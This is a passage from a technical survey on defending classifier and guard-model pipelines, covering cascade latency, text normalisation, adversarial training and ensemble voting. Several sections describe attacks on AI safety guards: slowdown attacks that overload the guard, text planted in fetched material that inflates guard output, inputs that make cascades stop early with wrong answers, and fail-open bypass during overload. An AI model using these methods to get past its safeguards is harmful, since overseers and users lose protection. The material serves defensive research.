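| 17% | Over 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

As escalation increases from 10% to 16%, the mean computing time per request rises only from 15 ms to 18.6 ms, but the mean wait for the guard becomes 16 times as long. If every guard call took exactly 60 ms, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply near capacity. At 90% utilisation, one escalated request in a hundred spends more than 2.7 seconds waiting for the guard and being checked. An operator therefore has to keep traffic well below the maximum of 167 requests a second calculated above.

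### Checking an answer while it streams

Output checks conflict with streaming. Suppose an LLM writes 200 tokens in two seconds, or 10 ms per token, and the guard again takes 60 ms. If the guard checks only the complete answer before it is shown, the user sees nothing for 2,060 ms. If the system shows each word as it is generated and checks the answer at the end, the guard cannot prevent harm because the user has already seen the text, as *PGuard* (2026) points out.

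A compromise is to release the answer in pieces. With pieces of 20 tokens, the first words appear after 260 ms, and the LLM writes each new piece while the guard checks the previous one, so the full answer still arrives after 2,060 ms. But the guard runs ten times per answer instead of once, so one guard server can handle fewer than two answers a second. The guard may also have to reread earlier pieces each time, because a harmful passage can extend over several of them. Pieces of fewer than six tokens would arrive faster than the guard could check them.

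*PGuard*, from a team at Alibaba, avoids the separate model by attaching a small classifier to the LLM and reading the internal values that the LLM already computes for each token. The check can still cause delays because the server generates text for many users in one batch. If the server pauses for one user's check, everyone in the batch waits, and the delay can be much longer than the check itself. *Trust The Typical* (2026) also builds its check into the software that serves the LLM, and examines several users' requests together. *PGuard* can also be the first stage of a cascade, in which a slower guard model reviews only the text that the classifier flags.

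### Attacks that trigger the costly stage

An attacker can exploit the steep rise in waiting times by sending messages that leave the classifier unsure. In the example with 100 requests a second, the guard is overloaded once more than 16.7% of requests escalate. If 10% of legitimate requests escalate and all of the attacker's do, the attacker can reach that point with only 7.4% of the traffic. Legitimate users will still wait even if the guard blocks all of these messages. A limit on total requests doesn't help, because the total has not changed.

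*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such an attack, on an image cascade. A small model on a device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. Slight changes to the pixels raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46% to 99.9% and doubled the mean computing time per attacked request. With half of the traffic under attack, the cloud server went from 63% utilisation to full capacity, and P99 latency for other users rose from 166 ms to 1,737 ms.

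That tenfold increase comes from a simulated queue based on measured processing times. With other request arrival patterns, the P99 rose by a factor of between 2.3 and 12.8. The attack also worked when the attacker could see only whether an image went to the cloud, with an escalation rate of 88.5% and at most 31 tries per image. In practice, response times might reveal this, since the small model took about 1 ms and the cloud model 27 ms. The text pipeline above would give a similar signal, since it takes 9 ms for most messages and 69 ms or more for the rest.

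Cascades of language models are also vulnerable. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked cascades of two or three models in which a small extra model decides after each answer whether to pass the query to the next model. Adding optimised text to the queries raised the token cost by up to 149% and the running time by up to 109%.

Some text classifiers have a cascade built into a single model, which stops after a few layers if it is already confident. *A Panda?* (2020) showed for image models that an attacker can prevent this early stop, and *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) showed the same for text. Attacks designed only to cause wrong labels, such as TextFooler, hardly slowed one of the text models, although they cut its accuracy by 7 to 25 percentage points. Attacks designed to slow the models lowered their efficiency scores by 0.06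 to 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how early a model decides. A robustness test that reports only accuracy can therefore miss a serious slowdown.

According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, adversarial training did not prevent this slowdown. Cleaning the input with a conversational model worked better, but running that model may well take more time than stopping early saves. The survey also describes a different form of adversarial training that almost completely reversed another slowdown attack but lowered accuracy on clean text by 8 to 18 percentage points.

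Attackers can also target the guard. A guard that answers with a single token, as in *Persona Guardrail*, spends nearly all its time reading the input, so its latency depends mostly on input length. A guard that writes out its reasoning can run for much longer. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that text planted in material fetched by an agent made such guards produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens, and increased latency by up to 148 times in complete systems. Other agents that shared the guard also had to wait.

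### Limits on work and what they cost

A hard limit on the guard's output or on the number of escalations works even if the attack isn't detected, but it also restricts legitimate requests that need more than the limit allows. Gu and colleagues warn in their survey that limits on separate stages don't guarantee a limit for the whole pipeline, because an attacker can stay just below each one and still overload the system.

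The *GateDrain* tests show that limiting escalations can also block many legitimate ones. Gu and colleagues first limited escalations per user, which failed when the attacker spread the same load over 250 identities. They then gave logged-in users priority and capped the total for everyone else. With the cap, P99 latency for legitimate users fell from about 1,700 ms to 85 ms, but the system turned away 52% of legitimate escalations from users who weren't logged in, answering those requests with the small model instead.

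In a security pipeline, that fallback means accepting a decision that the classifier has just marked as low-confidence. The alternatives are to let the message through unchecked or to block it. *From Shield to Target* found that letting messages through unchecked can allow attacks to bypass the defence during a slowdown, while blocking them causes false refusals. The operator has to choose among these three options before the guard is overloaded, and a test of the pipeline should include overload.

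### What an early decision gives up

A cascade saves time because the first stage's decision is sometimes final. The guard cannot correct these early decisions, so the pipeline keeps the classifier's misses among the messages it allows early and its false alarms among those it blocks early.

Suppose the classifier in the example handles messages as follows:

- **Attacks:** it allows 10%, escalates 30% and blocks 60%.
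- **Legitimate messages:** it allows 89%, escalates 10% and blocks 1%.

The guard misses 20% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate messages, regardless of the classifier's output. One message in a hundred is an attack.

| Design | Attacks missed | Legitimate messages blocked | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser and guard only | 20% | 2.0% | 61 ms |
| Classifier can allow or block early | 16% | 1.2% | 15 ms |
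| Classifier can only allow early | 28% | 0.2% | 16 ms |
| Classifier can only block early | 8% | 3.0% | 68 ms |

Nearly all the time saved comes from early "allow" decisions, because nearly all the messages are legitimate. If half of them were spam, as can happen in email, the last design would take 51 ms instead of 68 ms. In both designs with an early "allow", at least 10% of attacks get through even if the guard is perfect.

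In this example, the cascade with both kinds of early decision misses fewer attacks than the guard alone, because the classifier blocks some attacks that the guard would have missed. Sun and colleagues give the general condition. They divide the inputs according to the stage at which the cascade stops, and compare that stage's error rate with the final model's on the same inputs:

cascade error − final model's error = Σ P(stop at *i*) × (error of stage *i* − error of the final model)

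If the final model is at least as accurate as the cascade in every group and more accurate in one, the cascade is less accurate overall. Sun and colleagues consider this the usual case, but a cascade whose stages have different strengths can be more accurate than its final model. One of their cascades answered 78% of unaltered queries correctly, compared with 76% for its stronger model alone.

That advantage disappeared when Sun and colleagues altered the queries so that the cascade would stop early with a wrong answer. The cascade's accuracy fell to 21%, while the stronger model alone still answered 63% of the same altered queries correctly. The attack also made the cascade about 10% cheaper to run, so an operator watching only for rising costs would not have noticed it.

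The classifier can be confidently wrong even when no one is deliberately attacking it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that in GuardChain, a three-stage jailbreak filter, 72% of attacks from unfamiliar sources received a confident "benign" and never reached the last stage. An operator can look for such misses by also sending a random 1% of the early "allow" decisions to the guard. In the example, this would add about half a millisecond to the mean latency, but it would reveal only the attacks that the guard can recognise.

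## Experiments that combine text normalisation with adversarial training

Normalisation and adversarial training are among the defences that add the least delay when combined, because normalisation takes only milliseconds per text and adversarial training adds no delay once training is over. Using both adds little unless they correct different errors. Some experiments have found a benefit and others have found little, depending mainly on whether the training examples contained the tricks that the normaliser undoes.

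### A normaliser in front of retrained models

Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer (2022) uses only simple string operations. With a threshold of two punctuation marks per word, for example, it turns "h.a.t.e", which has three, into "h a t e" and then "hate", but leaves "isn't" unchanged. Its lookup tables cover decorative fonts and look-alike characters. It restores a masked word by matching its length and its first and last letters to a term on a list, so "k\*\*l" becomes "kill".

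Bitton and colleagues deliberately tested the normaliser on models that had already been through adversarial training. Five hate-speech classifiers came from a project called Learning from the Worst, in which people repeatedly wrote text to fool the current model and researchers retrained it on that text. Bitton and colleagues then applied character-level attacks to the project's 4,120 test examples. The table gives the average score of the five classifiers, in per cent.

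| Trick | Without normaliser | With normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Zero-width characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Punctuation inside words | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Spaces inside words | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Keyboard substitutes, such as "@" for "a" | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The classifiers were still vulnerable to all of these tricks after retraining. The normaliser almost completely reversed the effects of three of them but did not help with typos. Its largest gain was on a second test set, HateCheck, where zero-width characters had cut one classifier's score to 0.6%. The normaliser raised that score to 49.5%, the same as on unaltered text.

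Results were similar for models that judge whether a statement follows from given evidence, with gains of up to 29.1 points. Zero-width characters did not affect one of these models, BERT, because its tokenizer already discards them, so normalising them brought no benefit.

The published scores also show how the two defences interact. The classifier from the project's fourth round had more adversarial training than the one from the first round. On text with zero-width characters, they scored as follows:

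| | Without normaliser | With normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| First-round classifier | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Fourth-round classifier | 49.0 | 81.1 |

The extra training alone adds 14 points and the normaliser alone adds 23, but together they add 46, more than the sum. The later training rounds improved the classifier's handling of hateful wording, which helps much less when invisible characters break up the words. The test examples come from the same project as the training data, which probably favours the later classifier, but the result is consistent with the two defences correcting different errors.

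Neither defence helped much against typos. The same extra training raised the score on unaltered text from 57.8% to 81.1%, but the score on text with typos rose only from 54.0% to 59.9%.

Security specialists exploited this gap when they attacked the normaliser. They produced 98 samples of disguised hate speech, on which the normaliser raised the average score only from 39.5% to 41.3%. Many of the samples used typos or keyboard substitutes, and others used repeated letters ("hellllooooo") or emojis in place of words. The score combines samples from before and after the attackers received the code, so it does not measure how much the code helped them. Even the combination of normalisation and retraining that Bitton and colleagues recommend therefore leaves typos and keyboard substitutes largely unaddressed.

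### Training on the tricks that the normaliser undoes

Normalisation and adversarial training overlap much more when the training data include the character tricks that normalisation removes. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *DeBERTa-ConPara* with a classifier that distinguishes AI-written from human-written text. Much of their training data came from RAID, a benchmark that contains each text in its original form and in eleven attacked versions.

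The researchers trained one model on the unnormalised data and a second on normalised data. Normalisation turned three kinds of attacked text (look-alike characters, zero-width spaces and extra whitespace) back into the originals, so the second model never saw those attacks. The researchers then removed the duplicates this created. They scored both models on RAID's 672,000 hidden test texts, with and without the normaliser. The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts detected when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

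| Defence against character tricks | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces | Paraphrases | Unaltered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.0 | 1.1 | 82.8 | 95.3 |
| Attacked examples in training | 85.8 | 73.8 | 88.9 | 97.2 |
| Normaliser in use | 95.4 | 95.4 | 83.1 | 95.4 |
| Both | 97.0 | 97.0 | 89.6 | 97.0 |

The miss rate against zero-width spaces is 26.2% with adversarial training alone, 4.6% with the normaliser alone, and 3.0% with both. If the two defences failed independently, the combined rate would be 1.2%. The normaliser restores the original text, so the model makes the same mistakes as it does on unaltered text, and training on attacked examples cannot bring the miss rate below that level.

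Unaltered text gains the same 1.6 points, so even the last rise, from 95.4% to 97.0%, is not extra protection against character tricks. It may come from the larger training set, since removing duplicates removed about 35% of the second model's RAID texts, or from chance. Three training runs of one configuration that differed only in their random starting point varied by up to 10.7 points. The normaliser's effect is more certain because each comparison uses a single trained model.

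Mady and colleagues conclude that each defence largely substitutes for the other. They also trained a second pair of models with handcrafted features, such as sentence length, as extra input. Averaged over both pairs and all the test texts, the normaliser added 13.5 points for models that had not seen the tricks and 1.9 points for models that had seen them.

For paraphrases, the normaliser changed detection by less than one point. The experiment cannot show what adversarial training does against them, because both models had paraphrases in their training data.

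Adding many more attacked examples did not help much either. When Mady and colleagues trained on roughly six times as many, detection rose by about half a point on RAID but fell by 3.4 points on another benchmark, MAGE.

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), the report on a competition that also used RAID, supports the case for normalising look-alike characters. Without normalisation, the look-alike attack was difficult to withstand, even for competitors who had the code that produced it. The SMS study by Salman and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training transfers poorly to look-alike characters. Competitors also had difficulty with paraphrases and synonym swaps, which simple text cleaning does not solve.

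A normaliser can still help a model that has trained on similar attacks. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a Polish safety classifier on text with look-alike characters, digits in place of letters, and typos. Adding a normaliser at inference raised the classifier's average score on attacked text by 6.9 points and prevented two-thirds of the decision changes that attacks had caused. Górski and colleagues describe the test as partly a closed loop, because a normaliser that reverses known substitutions will do well on a test made with the same substitutions.

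### Correcting typos with a word recogniser

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a small neural network, the recogniser, before the classifier to repair typos by predicting the intended words. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. They trained it to recover the original words from film reviews full of artificial typos, using the rest of the sentence as context.

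The attack tried every permitted one-letter edit until the classifier's output changed. It could swap, delete or insert letters, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, but only inside words of at least four letters.

| Defence for a BERT classifier of film reviews | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after a one-letter attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% |
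| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Best word recogniser | 88.3% | 75.0% |

Against swaps alone, accuracy with the recogniser was 88.3%, exactly as high as without an attack.

The adversarially trained classifier did well on its training examples but failed against attacks on new words. The recogniser had also trained on attacked text, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute its advantage to more direct feedback. It had a correct answer for every word, whereas the classifier had only one label per review. The comparison is therefore partly between two ways of learning from typos. Pruthi and colleagues did not put an adversarially trained classifier behind the recogniser, so their results cannot show whether the gains are additive.

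According to *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), researchers at first thought typo correctors were a sufficient defence, but later experiments showed that adversarial training with character edits also improves robustness. The poor 2019 result for adversarial training may therefore not apply to newer methods.

Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways of handling a word that the recogniser could not identify: leave it unchanged, pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a". Using the second recogniser produced the fewest wrong words, 6.9% compared with 10.6% for neutral replacement, but neutral replacement gave higher accuracy under attack, 75% compared with 73%.

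Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the recogniser's sensitivity, which measures how many different inputs to the classifier an attacker can produce by trying many typos. If 100 misspelled versions of a sentence lead to 15 different corrected sentences, the sensitivity is 15%. For classifiers that distinguish every spelling, as BERT does, sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words passed through unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with neutral replacement.

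### Recognising characters by their shape

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, tested whether a model can deal with disguised letters if it has information about their shape. Their attack replaced letters at random with similar-looking ones. They compared four defences:

- **Adversarial training.** The training text had one character in five replaced in the same manner.
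- **Visual character embeddings.** An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a character inside a model. Here the numbers came from a 24-by-24-pixel image of the character, so "e" and "é" had similar values from the start.
- **Adversarial training with visual embeddings.**
- **Rule-based recovery.** A program replaced every non-standard character with the standard one whose image was most similar. This is a normaliser.

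The tasks included labelling words by part of speech and classifying abusive comments. With half of all characters replaced, adversarial training improved part-of-speech labelling by about 12 points relative to its score on clean text. Visual embeddings alone made it slightly worse, but the two together improved it by about 20 points. Eger and colleagues suggest that a model needs training on disguised text before it can make good use of the visual information.

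Rule-based recovery was nearly perfect when the attack only added one fixed accent to each letter. When the attack used a wider range of replacements, adversarial training with visual embeddings did better than rule-based recovery on every task except abusive comments. Eger and colleagues did not test rule-based recovery together with adversarial training. The visual embeddings are the closest substitute in their experiments, since they use the same images without assigning each character to a particular letter.

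All four defences still fell short of human readers, who recovered at least 93% of characters when the attack replaced 80% of them. When the attack replaced 90%, performance on grouping words into phrases stayed below 60% of the score on clean text, even with the combined defence.

### Normalise first, then check

A normaliser protects only the stages that come after it. Suppose a filter blocks any message containing "prize", and a spammer writes "pri·ze", where the dot stands for a zero-width space. The filter will block the message only if the normaliser has already removed that space.

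| Order | What happens |
|---|---|
| Filter, then normaliser | The filter finds no "prize" and lets the message through. The normaliser removes the space, and the assistant receives "prize". |
| Normaliser, then filter | The normaliser removes the space. The filter finds "prize" and blocks the message. |

Filtering before normalising is worse than missing a word, because the normaliser repairs the attacker's message after it has passed the filter. Content checks should therefore generally run after normalisation, but a detector that looks for odd characters needs the original text. The normaliser can also output the number of characters it changed, which gives later stages the same warning without a separate detector.

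Order matters within the normaliser too. The program used by Mady and colleagues works in this sequence:

1. Convert Cyrillic, Greek and other look-alikes to Latin letters with a table.
2. Replace curly quotation marks, long dashes and similar symbols with plain ones.
3. Separate accented letters into letter and accent, and delete the accent.
4. Delete invisible formatting characters.
5. Reduce repeated spaces to one.

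A search for masked words, like the one in Meta's program, should run after the fourth step because it relies on word length, which a hidden character would change.

The table in the first step is necessary because Unicode's standard normalisation forms do not merge letters from different alphabets. NFKC, which developers often use to clean text, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones but leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a look-alike attack on a detector of AI-written text succeeded 41% of the time both before and after NFKC normalisation.

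### Which text the classifier should train on

Developers usually train the classifier on the normaliser's output, because that is the text it will receive in use. This matters most when the normaliser changes ordinary text. Pruthi and colleagues tested their recognisers on detecting whether two sentences have the same meaning. The recogniser that used neutral replacements turned some correctly spelled names into "a", and accuracy without any attack fell from 89% to 84%. A classifier trained on the recogniser's output might have adapted to the missing names, but they trained the two parts separately.

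The results of Mady and colleagues qualify this advice. Normalising a training set that contains attacked examples deletes those examples. Of 1,892 texts in a sample from RAID, only 1,223 were still distinct after normalisation. The best result over all the test texts, 96.6%, came from training on the original data and normalising only at inference. Normalising both the training data and the inputs at inference gave 94.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

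The difference is much larger if the classifier runs without the normaliser, which could happen if the normaliser crashes or another team calls the classifier directly. Detection then falls to 79.5% for the model trained on normalised text, but only to 93.8% for the model trained on the original data. Training on attacked examples therefore provides a backup, even though it adds little while the normaliser is running.

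Training on the original data did no harm in this experiment because the normaliser hardly changed ordinary English. On two benchmarks without character tricks, detection rates with and without the normaliser were the same to four decimal places. If a normaliser makes larger changes, a developer could keep the attacked examples and add normalised copies of ordinary text, so that the classifier learns from both forms.

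### What normalisation damages

Each operation that removes a disguise can also damage legitimate text. The examples below assume that the normaliser applies each operation without exceptions.

| Operation | Effect on legitimate text |
|---|---|
| Convert Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin | The Russian word "оса" (wasp) becomes a meaningless Latin "oca" |
| Delete accents | The Polish word "sąd" (court) becomes "sad" (orchard) |
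| Delete invisible characters | Persian letters that should stay apart join up, and a family emoji splits into separate people |
| Reduce repeated spaces | Python code loses the indentation that defines its structure |
| Delete punctuation inside words | The code "a[i].b[j].c" becomes "aibjc" |

If a phishing link imitates a bank's address with a Cyrillic "а", converting that letter to a Latin "a" produces the bank's real address and removes the evidence of fraud. Górski and colleagues exclude web addresses, email addresses and numbers from normalisation, and leave Polish accents unchanged. Attackers can exploit such exceptions by making a disguised word look like a web address.

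Normalisation did little damage in published tests. On unaltered text, Meta's normaliser lowered a model's score by at most 0.6 points. In the experiment by Mady and colleagues, normalisation reduced detection by 0.09 to 0.24 points in nine of RAID's twelve categories. But these tests used English text that contained little of the material in the table above. Mady and colleagues leave open whether their method works for other scripts. Eger and colleagues saw a small loss even in English, because their program altered foreign words.

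Sperduti and Moreo describe losses from normalisation that a test of accuracy on clean text can miss. Dialect spellings can matter in a literary translation, and "goooood" expresses more enthusiasm than "good". A stray "ñ" beside an "l" suggests that the writer used a Spanish keyboard, which could help identify the author of an anonymous text.

For a spam filter, this damage affects only the decision, because the recipient still receives the original message. But an LLM needs the original text to translate Russian or correct Python code. If a guard model checks only a normalised copy, the guard and the LLM process different text, and attackers look for such mismatches. The guard can instead check both versions and block the request if either looks harmful, but this doubles the number of guard calls and gives each legitimate request a second chance of being wrongly refused.

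## Experiments that combine adversarial training with ensembles of classifiers

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the attacks its developers thought of. An ensemble offers some protection against other attacks, because an attack that fools one classifier may fail against another that processes text differently. In the experiments so far, ensembles have helped most against attacks missing from the training data. They also block more legitimate messages unless more of the classifiers must agree before a message is blocked, and requiring that agreement removes most of the protection.

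### Training on two attacks and testing on the others

Salman and colleagues trained seven spam classifiers on about 57,000 text messages from 2012 to 2024. Three use weighted word counts (a support vector machine, a random forest and LightGBM). The other four are neural networks: fastText, a convolutional network, a small version of BERT, and an LSTM, which processes a message word by word.

The researchers then altered 300 spam messages from outside the training set in nine ways. Six of the attacks are visible: a space inside a word, an inserted letter, a deleted letter, two swapped letters, a letter replaced by a symbol, and a word replaced by one of similar meaning. The other three use invisible characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, and control characters that reverse the reading direction. The figures below exclude the control characters because they do not survive SMS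 delivery.

Salman and colleagues retrained BERT, the most accurate of the seven models, in two ways. For one version, they took a tenth of the spam and added copies altered by all the attacks. For the other, they used only inserted letters and invisible characters, so every other attack was new to the model. The table shows the percentage of spam each version caught.

| Attack | Plain BERT | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all attacks |
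|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Inserted letter | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Invisible characters | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Space inside a word | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Symbol for a letter | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Similar word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |

Salman and colleagues conclude that adversarial training transfers almost completely to similar attacks but leaves a 19.8-point gap on look-alike letters (79.7% against 99.5%). The 99.5% may be too high, because they describe the attacked training examples as coming from the test set in one passage of their methods and from the training set in a later one.

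The conclusion about transfer needs qualifying because plain BERT (first column) already caught at least 94% of the spam with visible changes, so training could add only two or three points there. Training added 38 points on look-alike letters, which the model had never trained on. Transfer to this attack was large but incomplete, since a fifth of the spam still got through.

The researchers altered only the spam in the training data, so BERT could learn that odd characters are themselves a sign of spam. This may explain both the transfer and the rise in legitimate messages wrongly flagged, from 0.30% to 0.82% with full training. The researchers did not test legitimate messages with odd characters, such as those from someone who mixes two alphabets.

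### What a vote adds to training

The researchers next combined BERT with fastText and the LSTM, flagging a message if any of the three did. They tested this ensemble with plain BERT and with the version trained on two attacks. The results for look-alike letters make it possible to roughly separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the ensemble.

| Version of BERT | BERT alone | Any of three models flags |
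|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.3% | 83.4% |
| Trained on two other attacks | 79.7% | 88.6% |
| Trained on all attacks | 99.5% | Not tested |

Adversarial training alone cuts the share of spam missed from 58.7% to 20.3%, and the ensemble vote alone cuts it to 16.6%. If each defence removed the same fraction of misses whether or not the other was in use, 5.7% of the spam would get past both. The reported figure is twice that, 11.4%, so the two defences partly catch the same messages.

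The 88.6% is less certain than the other figures. Salman and colleagues give that number in their table of results but 91.4% in one passage of the text, and neither fits their other results. The shares of messages flagged by at least one, at least two and all three models should add up to the sum of the three models' separate rates, because both totals measure the average number of models that flag a message. The totals nearly match with plain BERT (147.2 and 147.1 percentage points) but not with the trained BERT (157.8 and 185.5). At least one of the published rates must therefore be wrong or come from a different model, so the size of the combined gain is uncertain.

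A vote that includes the fully trained BERT was not tested. It could add little against look-alike letters, because that BERT alone misses only 0.5% of the spam that uses them. It also flags fewer legitimate messages than the three-model vote (0.82% compared with 2.94%). Training on a known trick, or normalising it away, therefore works better than adding voters. The vote is more useful against tricks that nobody has anticipated.

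### The choice of voting rule

The number of models that must agree matters more than the number that vote. The next table gives the percentage of spam caught by ensembles containing plain BERT.

| Models and votes needed | Unaltered | Space in a word | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, any one | 99.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 83.4 |
| Three models, majority | 99.2 | 80.1 | 76.8 | 45.4 |
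| Three models, all | 90.8 | 43.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |
| Seven models, any one | 99.7 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 85.0 |
| Seven models, majority | 89.0 | 32.9 | 20.2 | 17.6 |
| Seven models, all | 51.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Majority voting among all seven models did far worse than BERT alone, which caught 94.9% of the spam with invisible characters. The four additional models were weak, and three of them caught less than a fifth of altered spam, so they outvoted the models that detected it. When one vote was enough to flag a message as spam, adding the four models did not reduce detection, but it raised the share of look-alike spam caught by only 1.6 points.

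However, ensembles can wrongly flag legitimate messages. The three-model vote wrongly flagged 2.86% of them, nearly all because of the LSTM, which wrongly flags 2.9% by itself. In a separate ensemble of freely available spam models, going from three members to five raised the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 13.8%, mostly because one added model wrongly flags 13% on its own. Operators should therefore check each model's false-positive rate before adding it to an ensemble.

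Salman and colleagues report a rate of 11.3% for an ensemble of five of their own models. This is impossible if their figures for the individual models are right. Under the any-flag rule, an ensemble's rate cannot exceed the sum of its members' rates, and the rates of all seven models add up to only 6.4%.

They recommend a majority or unanimous vote for banking alerts and one-time passwords, where a blocked message can lock someone out of an account, and a larger any-flag vote for channels full of marketing. They publish no false-alarm rates for the stricter rules, but their other figures set an upper limit. For a majority vote to block a legitimate message, two of the three models must flag it, and at least one of them must be fastText or BERT. Those two flag 0.34% and 0.30% of legitimate messages, so the majority vote flags at most 0.64%. However, it misses more than half of the spam with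 look-alike letters.

### False alarms when spam is rare

Salman and colleagues tested on equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, but real traffic contains less spam. They cite estimates ranging from 13% in an older collection to 35% of all text messages today. Precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam, falls as spam becomes rarer. If a share π of messages is spam, the filter catches a share T of it, and it wrongly flags a share F of legitimate messages, then:

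precision = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

They calculated this only for the fully trained BERT. Applying the formula to two of their ensembles gives the other rows.

| Filter | Legitimate messages flagged | Precision at 20% spam | At 10% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on all attacks | 0.82% | 97% | 93% | 86% |
| Any of three, with BERT trained on two attacks | 2.94% | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Any of seven freely available models | 13.90% | 64% | 44% | 27% |

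If 5% of messages are spam, about one in seven of the messages BERT flags is legitimate. The share is more than one in three for the three-model vote and nearly three in four for the seven freely available models. These calculations assume that the filters catch the same share of spam and wrongly flag the same share of legitimate messages in real traffic as in the test.

### Attacks that transfer from one model to another

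A vote among classifiers fails when a message written to fool one of them also fools the others. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from TextFooler's developers, whose attack swaps words for synonyms. Texts crafted to fool a convolutional network did so every time, and they also fooled an LSTM in 84.9% of cases and BERT in 90.2%.

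If those three models were combined in a spam filter, a majority vote would catch at most 9.8% of the attacks, because the convolutional network would miss every attack, so the other two would both have to flag it. The any-flag rule would catch at most 24.9%. The attacker would need access to only one of the three models.

Models trained on similar messages learn to rely on similar words, so replacing those words weakens the evidence available to all the models. The effect of character tricks, by contrast, depends on the tokenizer. The LSTM in the SMS study has a vocabulary of 14,000 words and treats every other word as the same "unknown" symbol. It caught about 72% of the altered spam whether the words contained invisible characters or look-alike letters. BERT, whose tokenizer usually discards zero-width characters, caught 94.9% of the spam with invisible characters but only 41.3% of the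 spam with look-alike letters. Although the LSTM was weaker overall, it compensated for BERT's worst weakness, which was look-alike letters.

Salman and colleagues chose their ensemble with this in mind, citing 2021 experiments by Yuan and others in which differences in tokenization affected transfer more than differences in architecture, embeddings or model size. Transfer was also not symmetric in those experiments, so texts that fool model A may fool model B even if texts written against B rarely fool A. The SMS results are consistent with a benefit from different tokenizers but cannot isolate it, because the three models also differ in size and architecture. Isolating it would require an ensemble of models that differ only in their tokenizers.

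Even these dissimilar models shared many failures. When BERT had no adversarial training, 16.6% of the spam with look-alike letters got past all three models, compared with the 10.8% expected if they failed independently. For spam with invisible characters, 3.8% got past all three, compared with an expected 0.9%. The attacks were also fixed, and an adaptive attacker could search for messages that fool every model.

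### Voting among altered copies of one text

A single model can act as an ensemble. In image recognition, a 2018 defence added random noise inside one network during training and use, and treated repeated runs as an ensemble. More runs give a steadier answer but take more computation. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) adapted the approach to text, where noise must preserve the meaning of words.

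Their method, DNE, starts from a list of synonyms for each word. It replaces the word's embedding (its list of numbers inside the model) with a random mixture of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms:

mixture = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here x₁ to xₘ are the embeddings. DNE draws the weights β from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions, so they are never negative and add up to 1. The mixture therefore always lies between the synonyms.

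1. During training, DNE draws mixtures for all the words in a text. It also includes synonyms of synonyms, because an attacker may already have replaced the original word.
2. It adjusts the weights in the direction that most increases the model's error, which produces difficult examples inside the same region. This is the adversarial training.
3. The model trains on these examples, and each update moves the embeddings of all the synonyms involved together.
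4. In use, DNE draws 16 mixtures for each incoming text, runs the model on all of them, and averages the answers, giving more weight to confident ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested DNE on film reviews attacked with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the most successful synonym swaps. An undefended LSTM classified none of the attacked reviews correctly. Ordinary adversarial training raised its accuracy to 32.0%, and DNE raised it to 77.2%. On unaltered reviews, DNE lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 88.2%.

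A simpler ensemble used an LSTM trained on text with words replaced by random synonyms. In use, it classified copies of each input altered in the same way and combined the answers. Against the same attack, it was right only 8.1% of the time. Random copies achieve little by themselves because they rarely contain the worst combination of synonyms, which an attacker searches for.

The researchers also removed the parts of DNE one at a time, in a version that scored 75.4% under the genetic attack. Accuracy fell by 45.0 points without the synonyms of synonyms and by 34.6 without adversarial training. Updating the embeddings separately lowered it by 12.8 points, and running the model on one mixture instead of voting over 16 lowered it by only 9.4. In this design, most of the protection came from training, and the vote, which multiplies the computation for every request, contributed least. No test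 used the vote alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

The experimental setting favoured adversarial training. DNE took its synonym lists from the same source as the genetic attack, so it trained on nearly the same substitutions that the attacker could use. The results provide little evidence of robustness to paraphrases or character-level changes, against which such lists would not help.

### Voting over both rewordings and models

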